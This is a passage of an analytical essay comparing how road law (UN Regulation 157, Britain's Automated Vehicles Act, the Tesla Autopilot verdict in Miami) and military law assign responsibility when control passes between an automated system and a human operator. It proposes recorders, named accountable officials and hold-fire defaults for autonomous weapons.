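Under the term "context-appropriate," a ship's gun could shoot at an incoming missile without meeting all of these conditions, because nobody is aboard the missile and the crew may have only seconds. The context is different when an unidentified boat approaches an anchorage, because the crew has more time and there may be fishermen aboard the boat. On this reading, the patrol vessel would fail on the second point and most of the third.

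The main clause of the American directive requires "judgment" but not "control", which matters for transfers. A commander exercises judgment by deciding to launch a weapon with suitable limits, even if nobody can reach it afterwards, whereas control suggests that somebody can still change what it does. A treaty that required both would be hard to reconcile with weapons that no one can recall, including some missiles that armies have used for decades. Its supporters would have to exempt those missiles openly or explain why a long unsupervised flight is acceptable for them but not for a drone.

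The phrase also leaves open who decides what the context requires. If commanders decide, a shortage of time will usually seem to justify less control. A treaty could instead specify in advance what a few cases require, as Amoroso and Tamburrini propose. The group of experts now has two years to try to agree on such terms, and any member state can block agreement.

### How road law handles the same moment

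Road law has become more specific than military law about who is in charge and when. UN Regulation 157 is a technical standard for cars that can keep their lane and speed by themselves on motorways. When such a car can't continue, it must signal the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car slows to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds after the signal before it starts to slow down, unless there is a severe failure. Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time in simulators.

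The car must also carry a recorder that stores when the system switched on and off, when it asked the driver to take over, when the driver overrode it and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. These records show whether the driver or the system was driving at a given second, but not what the driver had noticed. The regulation sets conditions for approving a car and leaves liability to each country.

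Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the term "user-in-charge" for the person who could take over driving from the car. While an approved self-driving feature is driving, this person is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives, and a company answers to the regulator for it. The person still has other duties, such as having insurance. When the car signals for a takeover, a transition period begins, and the immunity generally ends once the person takes control or the period runs out.

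The law transfers some responsibilities, leaves others in place, and protects a person who is still working out what is happening. Operator B had no such protection and was accountable for the shore station from the moment of relieving A, with two minutes' knowledge of the boat.

Fixing the moment when responsibility passes to the user doesn't settle who is responsible for mistakes already under way. If a car turns the wrong way into a one-way street and then asks its user to take over, the user who takes the wheel is already driving illegally and needs a few seconds to get out of the way. It would be unfair to punish the user for the turn, but reasonable to punish them for continuing down the street for another kilometre. A court needs to separate the situation the user inherited from what the user then did, so the recorder should log the time of the request and keep data from the minutes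 before it.

An earlier British law, from 2018, covers compensation separately. When an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victims don't have to wait while the insurer and the manufacturer argue about the software.

### The verdict against Tesla

An American case shows what a jury may do when the law leaves a human in charge throughout. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in the Florida Keys with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and adjusts speed, but the driver has to supervise it. McGee bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

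In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a bystander's death in a Model S crash. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese report based on the car-news site Electrek, lists about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court hearing the case, to cancel the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $129 million and the total to about $172 million. In September, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported the plaintiffs' reply that the jury had heard enough evidence that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car contributed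 to the crash. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that Tesla blames McGee's recklessness and denies that any defect caused the crash. The appeal was still pending on 9 November, so the verdict may not stand.

McGee had formal control throughout, but the jury still held Tesla partly responsible for how he used the car. Tesla has stressed that his foot was on the accelerator, overriding the car's speed control. If so, he controlled the speed while the car steered, a partial transfer of control that he may not have understood.

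A military court that followed the same reasoning could hold B responsible for saying yes and the navy responsible for leading B to rely on the word "hostile". But the jury used the 33 per cent figure to divide damages, so it doesn't make McGee one-third less guilty.

The verdict also contrasts with the Tempe case, in which only the safety driver faced charges. The facts of the two cases differ, but civil courts can hold a company liable more easily because they don't need to find that any one employee had a guilty mind.

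### Which parts could work in war

Armed forces could copy some of these rules almost directly. Others depend on conditions that exist on a motorway and not in a battle.

| Road rule | Obstacle in war | A version that might work |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum warning before a takeover | An attack may leave no time | A minimum for requests the machine can foresee, with earlier notice when it first labels something hostile |
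| A stop if nobody responds | A vessel or vehicle that stops is easy to hit | Keep moving, but hold fire |
| A recorder | Secrecy, and weapons that destroy themselves | Copies sent to a store outside the unit before the weapon is released |
| A company that answers while the machine drives | The armed forces choose the settings, and suppliers have legal protection | A named official who accepted the system and its settings |
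| An insurer that pays first | No ordinary motor policy covers a battle | Fixed payments by the state without proof of fault |

The fallback is less of a problem than it first appears because a system can cease fire even when stopping would be unsafe. An uncrewed boat, for example, can retreat at full speed with its missiles disabled. Holding fire is dangerous mainly when something is about to hit people, such as a missile approaching a ship. Commanders could allow automatic fire against such objects and treat an unanswered request to fire as a refusal in all other cases. A self-driving car, by contrast, must control its speed and direction whether or not anyone responds.

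Secrecy is an obstacle, but military prosecutors and inspectors can see classified records, and courts can hear evidence in private. The main danger is that the unit under investigation also controls the log. Similarly, the plaintiffs in the civilian Miami case reportedly needed an outside specialist to recover crash data that Tesla had said it couldn't find. A navy could send each vessel's log automatically to an inspector outside the chain of command, who would release it only for an inquiry. Victims from another country would still have to trust that inspector. Even the ICC has procedures that let a state withhold information to protect its national security.

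Holding the supplier liable would be difficult in the United States. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled in Boyle v. United Technologies that military contractors are generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. The rule encourages suppliers to disclose those dangers. If the supplier of the patrol vessel had warned that a dead radio could make a boat look hostile, responsibility would pass to whoever read the warning and accepted the vessel anyway. That person's name should be recorded before the first patrol.

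British drivers can have immunity because a company is responsible for the car while it drives itself. An army could similarly protect its operators for the first minutes after a takeover, provided that the official who accepted the system is responsible for the decisions it made beforehand. If the army protected operators without naming that official, nobody would have to explain those decisions.
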